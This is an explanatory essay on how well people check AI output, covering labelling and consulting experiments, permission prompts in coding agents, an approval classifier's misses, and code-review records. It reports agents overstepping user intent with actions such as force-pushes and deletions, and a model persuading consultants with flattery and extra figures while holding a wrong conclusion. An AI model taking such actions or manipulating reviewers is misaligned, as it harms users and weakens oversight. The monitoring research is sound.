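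Themes are partly a matter of judgement, so moving towards GPT-4's answer is not necessarily a mistake. The workers who saw proposals failed simple comprehension questions about as often as the others, so they had not stopped reading. But their labels could have changed a study's findings. People working alone gave the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's labels as text gave it to 19, which moved it from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to one of the more common ones.

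Agreement between labellers, which researchers usually take as a sign of reliable labels, does not show reliability when all the labellers have seen the same AI suggestions. Grading the model against labels that people approved after seeing its answers is also misleading. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

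In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check carbon dioxide emissions figures, presented as an AI's work, against tables in company reports that showed the right answers. They randomly assigned some people to correct any error they flagged. Those people flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures. A photograph labeller who needs one extra keystroke to disagree has the same incentive to accept the AI's answer, on a smaller scale. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect in the experiment.

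The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, which the researchers surveyed before the task. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Doubt about AI was probably more useful here than in the experiment on security repairs, because participants could resolve their doubts by checking the table. However, the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may simply have been more careful people.

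### Consultants inside and outside a model's ability

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants on work close to their own. The consultants had more at stake than online workers do in a labelling task, because good performance could affect their bonuses. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it.

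About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as segmenting the market and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did this kind of work well. Graders who did not know who had used AI gave the work an average score of 4.4 out of 10 when consultants had no AI, 5.7 when they had GPT-4, and 5.9 when they had both GPT-4 and the training. Consultants with GPT-4 also finished more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster.

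The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had built this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the materials. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence score out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
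| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

If anything, the training made the results worse, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The training taught people to use the tool well, which may have encouraged them to rely on it.

The coherence scores came from graders who did not know the right answer and judged how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. GPT-4 improved the scores of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Wrong recommendations written with its help scored roughly 7, compared with about 6 for right ones written without it. A manager who later judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would therefore have preferred many of the wrong ones.

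The researchers chose this single case because GPT-4 would fail it, so the drop from 84% does not show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. Current models might well solve it, but consultants would still find it hard to predict which future cases a model will get wrong, because the two halves of the experiment looked about equally difficult to the people doing them.

*How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants at the same firm who tried to check GPT-4's answer to a brand case by questioning it. Its replies first added figures supporting the original recommendation. When the consultants pushed further, the replies added apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion. A newer model might change its answer more easily, but that would not help a consultant who had challenged a correct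 one. In either case, the consultant would be relying on the model to check its own claim. The researchers advise checking facts outside the chat and having a separate model criticize the answer.

### When a person and an AI together beat both alone

Experiments on diagnosis can measure how much AI advice adds to a person's own accuracy. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants classified medical images with and without AI. In the AI session, they gave their own answer before seeing the model's. Accuracy was 60.4% without AI and 65.3% with it. The first answers in the AI session were also 60.4% correct, so the gain came from seeing the advice.

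The size of the gain depended on who decided which answers were correct. The researchers also compared the answers with an independent radiologist's readings on 27 clear cases. By that standard, people scored 78.4% alone and 80.8% with AI, half the original gain. The model alone scored 77.8%, the same as giving the more common answer every time. Averages can also hide differences between people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research in which AI help unpredictably improved some readers' performance and worsened others', and other work in which people discounted correct advice.

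On the 27 clear cases, the combination did slightly better than either the people or the model alone. This is less common than one might expect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

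$$g = \frac{\text{score together} - \text{better of the two scores alone}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

A negative value means that the task would have gone better without one of the partners.

| Experiments | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
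| Person better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People working with AI did much better than people working alone (g = +0.64), but they often did worse than the AI alone. One experiment in the collection used the same setup and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

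The reason a reviewer can lower accuracy is easiest to see when there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting one means choosing the other. With $p$ again the share of wrong answers, and $d$ and $f$ the shares of wrong and right answers that the person rejects, the person improves on the AI alone only if

$$pd > (1-p)f.$$

For the hotel reviews, $p$ was 27%, so to improve accuracy people had to reject wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate at which they rejected right ones. They fell short. If they had rejected half of the wrong answers, for instance, the final accuracy of 69% implies that they also rejected about 24% of the right ones. With an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time, the required ratio is 19 to 1, so as models get better, reviewers have to become much more selective just to avoid lowering accuracy.

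The comparison with the better of the two is strict. An employer may not know in advance which is better, and the law may require a person to decide. The average also covers very different experiments, mostly with older systems that sorted items into categories. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

Later results do not suggest that this was the start of an improvement. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for and code experiments with generative AI, and found 420 suitable papers, nearly all new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) and worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects included the AI's performance alone, so there is much less evidence for the loss than for the gain. The agents may also have made errors, and the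 researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments gave similar results. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between those experiments could explain this.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful explanation for the earlier losses: participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, they found that participants typically judged about 30 items in one session without being told which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback. Among experiments where the AI explained its answers, the average g was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

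None of the experiments randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. If feedback does help, many workplaces are at a disadvantage, because it often arrives late or never. For example, a clerk who approves a promise of a refund within five days may not hear whether the shop kept that promise.

### Making people think before they accept

Some designers try to stop people from quickly accepting AI output by adding a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes them think at the moment of decision. Medicine has long used checklists and pauses before a diagnosis in the same way. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated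 AI suggested answers and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer first and could then revise, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table gives the share of participants who identified the right ingredient. The figures for correct suggestions are approximate and were calculated from the other two columns. Participants without AI answered the same questions without suggestions.

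| Design | Suggestion wrong | Suggestion right | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 67% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much worse than those who saw no suggestion. The explanations did not prevent this. Over all questions, forcing made no significant difference to the share of right answers, because people also seem to have followed good advice a little less often.

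That balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it were wrong on 5% of questions and people behaved as they did here, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. Forcing could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong output does far more damage than rejecting a correct one, as with a command that deletes a database.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Participants found them more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though these differences could be due to chance. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction could pick one that lets more errors through. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy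 effortful thinking did significantly better with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong.

Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait per message would add 20 minutes to the clerk's queue of forty. Answering first would take longer, since the clerk would have to write every reply before seeing the draft, which removes most of the reason for having a draft.

In labeling tasks, people need only seconds to give their own answer before seeing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, shows annotators the model's label only after they have chosen their own. An expert then reviews the cases where the two disagree. The model found some examples that people had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. The expert has to review only a small part of the data, but will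 not see mistakes that the annotator and the model share.

Longer outputs are harder to handle this way. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns plans in AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. The effect also depends on which answer requires extra effort. Buçinca and colleagues made people wait or answer first, whether or not they then accepted the suggestion. In the emissions task, only rejecting a figure required extra work, and people rejected fewer of the wrong ones. Rejecting a plan in a coding agent likewise takes more work than approving it.

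## Experiment and usage records on permission prompts

A coding agent's permission prompts also make a person stop and decide, but they can appear a hundred times a day, and nearly all concern harmless actions. In 2026 Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often people notice a dangerous one. The company was preparing to hand most of these decisions in Claude Code to a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks the agent's actions, and it compared the classifier's performance with people's.

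### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also had the classifier judge the same commands.

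Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester stopped. Both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

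Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but Anthropic's article does not mention whether the dangerous prompt was placed at random. If it was not, people who click quickly would have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it, and part of the drop would reflect differences between testers.

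Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, since testers also approved about 83% of the early commands. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts in their own work, not recognised the command as dangerous, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

### What a person adds to the classifier

If a tester had reviewed every command that the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If one request in a thousand were dangerous in ordinary work, a person who performed like these testers would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one command that the classifier had missed.

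The gain is small partly because testers did worst on the commands that the classifier got wrong. They stopped 15% of the commands it blocked and 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, testers would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Some of the commands were probably harder for anyone to recognise.

A user's main advantage over a classifier is knowing what they meant, but testers in this experiment had little chance to use it because the planted command was dangerous whatever they wanted. In an earlier evaluation, published in March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%.

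In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The classifier treated a related instruction as consent, but the user would know whether they had meant to allow the action. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they can't be used to estimate how often people catch such actions. They do suggest that people can catch some actions that this classifier lets through.

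Besides not getting tired, the classifier has the advantage of not seeing the agent's own explanations. Anthropic removes them so that a persuasive justification can't sway it, and leaves the user's messages and the agent's commands. The classifier caught fewer of the 52 actions when it was also given those explanations and the results of earlier commands. A person answering a prompt does see a short description of the command, and Kaufman and colleagues' experiment on assertions showed how a poor description can mislead a reviewer.

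A reviewer who refused everything would have a detection rate of 100%, so comparing the classifier with the testers also requires the share of harmless actions that each blocked. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's article on the tester study doesn't give this figure for the testers.

### Testers without a project of their own

Testers in the experiment had no real project to lose, whereas the shop's programmer would lose the customer database by approving the wrong command. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews older research on browser warnings that suggests this difference matters. In one laboratory study, 57 people saw a security warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% continued past it, compared with 36% of those who used their own passwords instead of playing a role. In another study,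 more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

People at work may therefore stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even if real stakes tripled the testers' detection rate to 41%, it would still be less than half of the classifier's. Other features of the design could have raised the testers' rate. They knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made some of them more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while a real one may look like the routine deletion of old branches.

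Anthropic was also testing its own product, and users who face fewer interruptions can get more out of it. The choice of commands matters because the classifier comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or switching off logging, and it would do especially well on commands that closely matched them. It is also unclear how many testers used a command line every day, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in one place and "developers" in another.

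Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, commented the day after the announcement that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly does not lead to safe behaviour. He also noted that the classifier would have let 11% of the harmful actions through. The gap between 13.6% and 89% for plainly dangerous commands is probably too large for the design's weaknesses to reverse, but the exact figures depend on the commands and the setting.

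### Warnings in browsers and on phones

Field data on browser warnings are more encouraging than the tester study. Akhawe and Felt recorded over 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed during normal browsing in May and June 2013. People clicked through between 9% and 23% of warnings about malicious software or fake websites. When the browser warned that it could not verify a site's identity, they clicked through 33% of the warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

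Part of the difference may come from false alarms. Nearly all the warnings about malicious or fake sites were correct, but a failed identity check often means only that the site's owner misconfigured something. Permission prompts are more like the identity warnings in this respect. Akhawe and Felt also found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. Technically skilled users, whom they identified by their use of pre-release browsers, seemed to ignore warnings more often than others did. This is discouraging for permission prompts in coding assistants, because most of the people who see them are programmers.

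People bypassed Chrome's identity warning much more often than Firefox's. False alarms can't explain the gap, since both browsers warned about the same kind of problem. Firefox by default remembered sites the user had accepted and didn't repeat the warning, while Chrome showed it every time. Bypassing the warning also took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. But the number of clicks can't fully explain the gap, because people also bypassed Chrome's warnings about malicious and fake sites more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one.

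Google later tested an identity warning whose visual design steered people towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points. A low detection rate is therefore partly due to how a prompt looks. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command appeared in the same kind of prompt as the routine ones, so a design that set risky commands apart might have raised the detection rate.

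Paying attention to a request also doesn't help someone who doesn't understand it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the lists of permissions, such as permission to send text messages, that Android phones showed before installing an app. They surveyed 308 users online and watched and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory group did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

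One in five of the laboratory group could describe in detail an occasion when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that these people could protect others by writing reviews of the apps. Users of coding agents can't protect each other this way, because each permission prompt concerns one command on one person's machine, and nobody else sees the command before it runs.

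### What an approval rate of 97% can show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign that many users click without reading. But if 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer also approves 97%. A log could expose careless reviewing only if dangerous requests were more common than refusals. With $A$ again the acceptance rate, $p$ the share of requests that are dangerous and $d$ the detection rate, the dangerous requests that people stop can't outnumber all their refusals, so

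$$pd \le 1-A, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d \le \frac{1-A}{p}.$$

An acceptance rate of 97% means that users reject 3% of requests. If 10% of requests were dangerous, users could be stopping at most 30% of the dangerous ones, and the log would be enough to show that they miss many. If 3% or fewer were dangerous, the detection rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

The second case is much more likely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on its models, and estimates that 0.8% were irreversible. Irreversible actions are not the same as dangerous ones, and these agents are not Claude Code. But if dangerous permission requests are about as rare, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 99% of requests, and most of the refusals in the log must have another cause, such as a user preferring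 to run the tests later.

For the same reason, a change in the approval rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic put the rate at 93% in March 2026, and it was 97% by August, so the share of refusals more than halved. Users may have become less careful, or the agents may have proposed fewer things worth refusing. Experiments that plant commands users should refuse avoid this problem, because the researchers know how many there are.

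Users reject 39% of plans, but that figure isn't a detection rate either, because nobody has counted how many of the plans were faulty. People who reject plans may still follow the agent's lead on decisions during the work. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Claude Code was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the 50 professional analysts working with it took that option 86% of the time.

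### Prompts that users switch off

The approval rate covers only the prompts that appear, and many users have turned some prompts off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts a particular interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python.

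A rule that lets an agent run Python without asking is, in practice, hardly narrower than permission to run anything, because it covers programs written after the user approved the rule. The agent could write a three-line script that empties a folder and then run it without a prompt.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. The software company Gusto adopted automatic approval because prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. For users who would otherwise skip the checks, the classifier adds review where there would be none, so it is much easier to justify for them than for users who read each prompt carefully. Automatic mode also suspends the broadest standing rules while it is on, so that the classifier checks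 the commands they cover.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. The rate was lower in automatic mode at every level of severity.

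These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what else the safety system flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, and 10 of each did serious harm. If the system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two arrangements were equally safe. The system might flag more harmless automatic sessions because the agent does more in them.

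Users also chose their own approval mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so manual sessions may have involved live databases more often. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that automatic approval reduces harm. It is better evidence that serious, unrequested damage happens in manual sessions, where a person is supposed to approve the agent's actions.

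### Experienced users watch and interrupt

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also measured how people's supervision of Claude Code changed with experience. It used data from late 2025 and early 2026, when the tool still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions.

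Anthropic infers that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

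The number of interruptions does not show how many dangerous actions people stopped, because people also interrupt for other reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the person already had enough help to continue alone. An interruption can also only stop an action that has not finished. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes a folder may finish before the person has read it.

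The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In about 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. These questions are rarer than permission prompts, so people may be more likely to read them. But this form of oversight depends on the agent noticing that it should ask, and it has no reason to ask if, for example, it has mistaken a live database for a test copy.

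The comparison between new and experienced users also has limits. The data on experience covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted the agent to work more independently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushed newcomers towards approving each step. Some of the change may come from people discovering the settings.

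Agents built by other companies also had less human supervision on harder tasks. Claude estimated that humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the gap is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

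### Automatic approval as the default

Anthropic introduced automatic mode as a preview in March 2026 and released it to all Claude Code users in July. On 7 August it announced that the mode would become the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August. Users who had set a different default kept it. On 22 October, Anthropic said that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on the same kinds of plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, current versions of Claude Code start sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code in automatic mode by default on every plan.

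The change moves human attention to other points in the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Anthropic also reports that, among business customers who have adopted automatic mode, the people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. These users may have been more productive to begin with, but colleagues still have to review the extra code.

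Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed already do this. Chad Kunsman at Gusto turns off automatic mode and checks each call by hand when a session can change the company's live cloud systems. Kai Zhou at Nuro does the same when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has set the classifier not to approve messages to other people.

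People caught little in the experiment, but an engineer who follows the advice and switches to manual approval for one risky change is in a better position than a tester on the fifty-first prompt. The engineer knows what they intended, expects danger and has something to lose. Nobody has yet measured how much better engineers do in this situation. Switching also has a drawback, because in manual mode the person's answer replaces the classifier's. A user can instead stay in automatic mode and write a rule that makes chosen commands, such as deployments, always wait for approval. The classifier then handles the routine commands, and the person has few enough prompts to read each one.

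## Records of code review inside firms and public repositories

With automatic approval, more human checking happens at the pull request, where colleagues receive the agents' code. A common worry is that these colleagues now get so much code that they approve it without reading it. Researchers can partly test this with work records, because software teams log when each change arrives, who comments on it and when someone approves it.

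### Firms before and after they adopted agents

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams. The records cover code, calendars and Jira, a program in which teams list tasks as "issues" and mark them resolved. They also show when each firm started using AI assistants and when it started using coding agents.

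The researchers could not assign tools to firms at random, so they compared firms that adopted them at different times, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose a bank adopts agents in March and an airline adopts them in September. Between February and August, the bank's monthly pull requests rise from 100 to 135 and the airline's from 100 to 110. If the bank's would have risen as much as the airline's without agents, the agents added 25 pull requests a month. The study averages many such comparisons, comparing adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted the tool or never do.

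The method works only if the bank and the airline would otherwise have grown at similar rates. If firms tend to buy agents just as they start a big project, the estimate is too high. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which probably has little to do with its growth. That is plausible, though a firm in a hurry to ship software can also speed up legal approval.

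The paper's results have changed across its several versions. The August 2026 version found that firms wrote much more code after agents arrived but did not resolve significantly more Jira issues. The data could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Issues might have grown larger, which would hide an increase in output, so the researchers predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found that the average did not change.

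Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes the paper's 14 November version, which covers fewer firms but five more months. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode about the paper, gives the same sample of 720,542 developers at 655 firms. The table shows the changes after firms adopted agents.

| | August version | November version |
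| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant rise | +14%, borderline significant |

The newer estimate for finished work is slightly above the upper limit from the older data. Better agents or the different set of firms could explain this. Finished work still grew less than half as much as the number of pull requests.

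### Slower reviews with more objections

In the August version, reviewers took longer, left more comments and asked for revisions more often. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French developer site Developpez.com, puts the increase in review time at 49% and reports that requests for revision nearly doubled. In the November version, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56%. Changes waited 60% longer for a reviewer, reviews took 59% longer once begun, and comments per change rose by 39%.

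These figures conflict with the claim that most teams approve code without reading it. Woodruff had made that claim in an essay two days earlier and withdrew it after seeing the paper. The longer wait is the weakest evidence, because code can also wait a long time for a careless reviewer. The comments and requests for revision are stronger evidence, because a reviewer who hasn't read the code has little to object to. Some of the extra comments may come from AI review tools, which 79% of the firms had adopted, but people still wrote most of them.

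Woodruff estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 23% and labour spent on review rose by 43%. Pull requests rose by 36% and lines of code by 44%, so review labour rose by about 6% per pull request and not at all per line. The comparison is rough, but firms seem to have moved little more than enough people into review to keep up with the extra code. That is a more modest response than the "reading harder" that Woodruff attributes to the typical firm.

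Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. If they tracked the faults that get past review, reviewers would have had to catch a larger share of faults than before. Suppose 20 of every 100 pull requests used to be faulty and reviewers caught ten of them. With 136 pull requests and the same fault rate, about 27 would be faulty, and reviewers would have to catch 17 (63%) to let through only ten. If the agents' drafts were worse than the old ones, as the paper's model implies, reviewers would have to catch an even larger share.

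Bug reports are probably too slow and too coarse to support that conclusion. Most of the software in use predates the agents, and some faults take months to appear. Counting them also gives a spelling mistake on a help page the same weight as a fault that takes the whole shop offline. Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

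A rule like that could lengthen approval times even if nobody read more carefully. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article on the August version, also raises this possibility. Stricter rules would explain the longer approval times better than they would explain the extra comments.

The firms may also be unusual, since a company that pays for engineering analytics presumably cares more than most about how its teams work. Some teams could approve everything and others argue over every line without this showing in the averages. The records also can't be used to calculate a detection rate. They are evidence against the idea that reviewers have generally stopped reading, but a reviewer can read a diff, leave three comments and still miss a defect.

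Firms can't easily shorten the review queue by hiring, because reviewers already knew the code in 83% of reviews and a new employee needs time to learn it. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341%.

Woodruff worries that managers will respond to numbers like these by trying to make review look faster, for instance by setting targets for the time to merge. Approval times would fall whether reviewers got better tools or stopped reading, so firms that set such targets would lose one of the few signs in their records that careful review is still happening.

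### From lines of code to released software

The gap between code and finished work also appears among developers on GitHub. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the output of more than 100,000 developers at six stages, from lines of code to releases (versions packaged for users). They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when hidden use of AI was less likely. The table gives the increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes.

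| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents the developer supervises | Agents working on their own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

By these estimates, someone who used all three kinds of tool would make about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The release figures are the least certain, because most developers never publish a release and the researchers could include only those who had published one before. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users and hardly at all among users of Codex or of Copilot's supervised agent, with wide margins of error.

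Developers may adopt a new tool when they are about to get busy, which would inflate all these numbers. To check, the researchers looked at people who bought GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features. The buyers' activity jumped at first and then returned to normal. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at 23% more commits. Even if that whole increase came from busy periods, it would be far below the 109% increase for supervised agents.

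Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as review. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more code without more effort produces no additional output. At high values, plenty of code could make up for a lack of review. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to zero. If effort became 10% more expensive relative to code, a firm trying to keep its costs down would use only about 2.5% more code per unit of effort.

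The model also predicts how much of a gain survives each stage. If the output of one stage grows by a factor $A$ and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of that next stage grows by

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity, and $\theta$ is the percentage rise in a stage's output when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. The researchers estimate $\theta$ at 0.75. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $\rho$ is −3, so doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 43%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 59%.

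The loss repeats at every stage. Autocomplete more than tripled the lines of code, but the formula predicts only about 9% more releases after five stages, close to the 10% in the table. In this model, even unlimited code would add less than half a percentage point to that prediction. Agents can increase releases more because they also help with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests.

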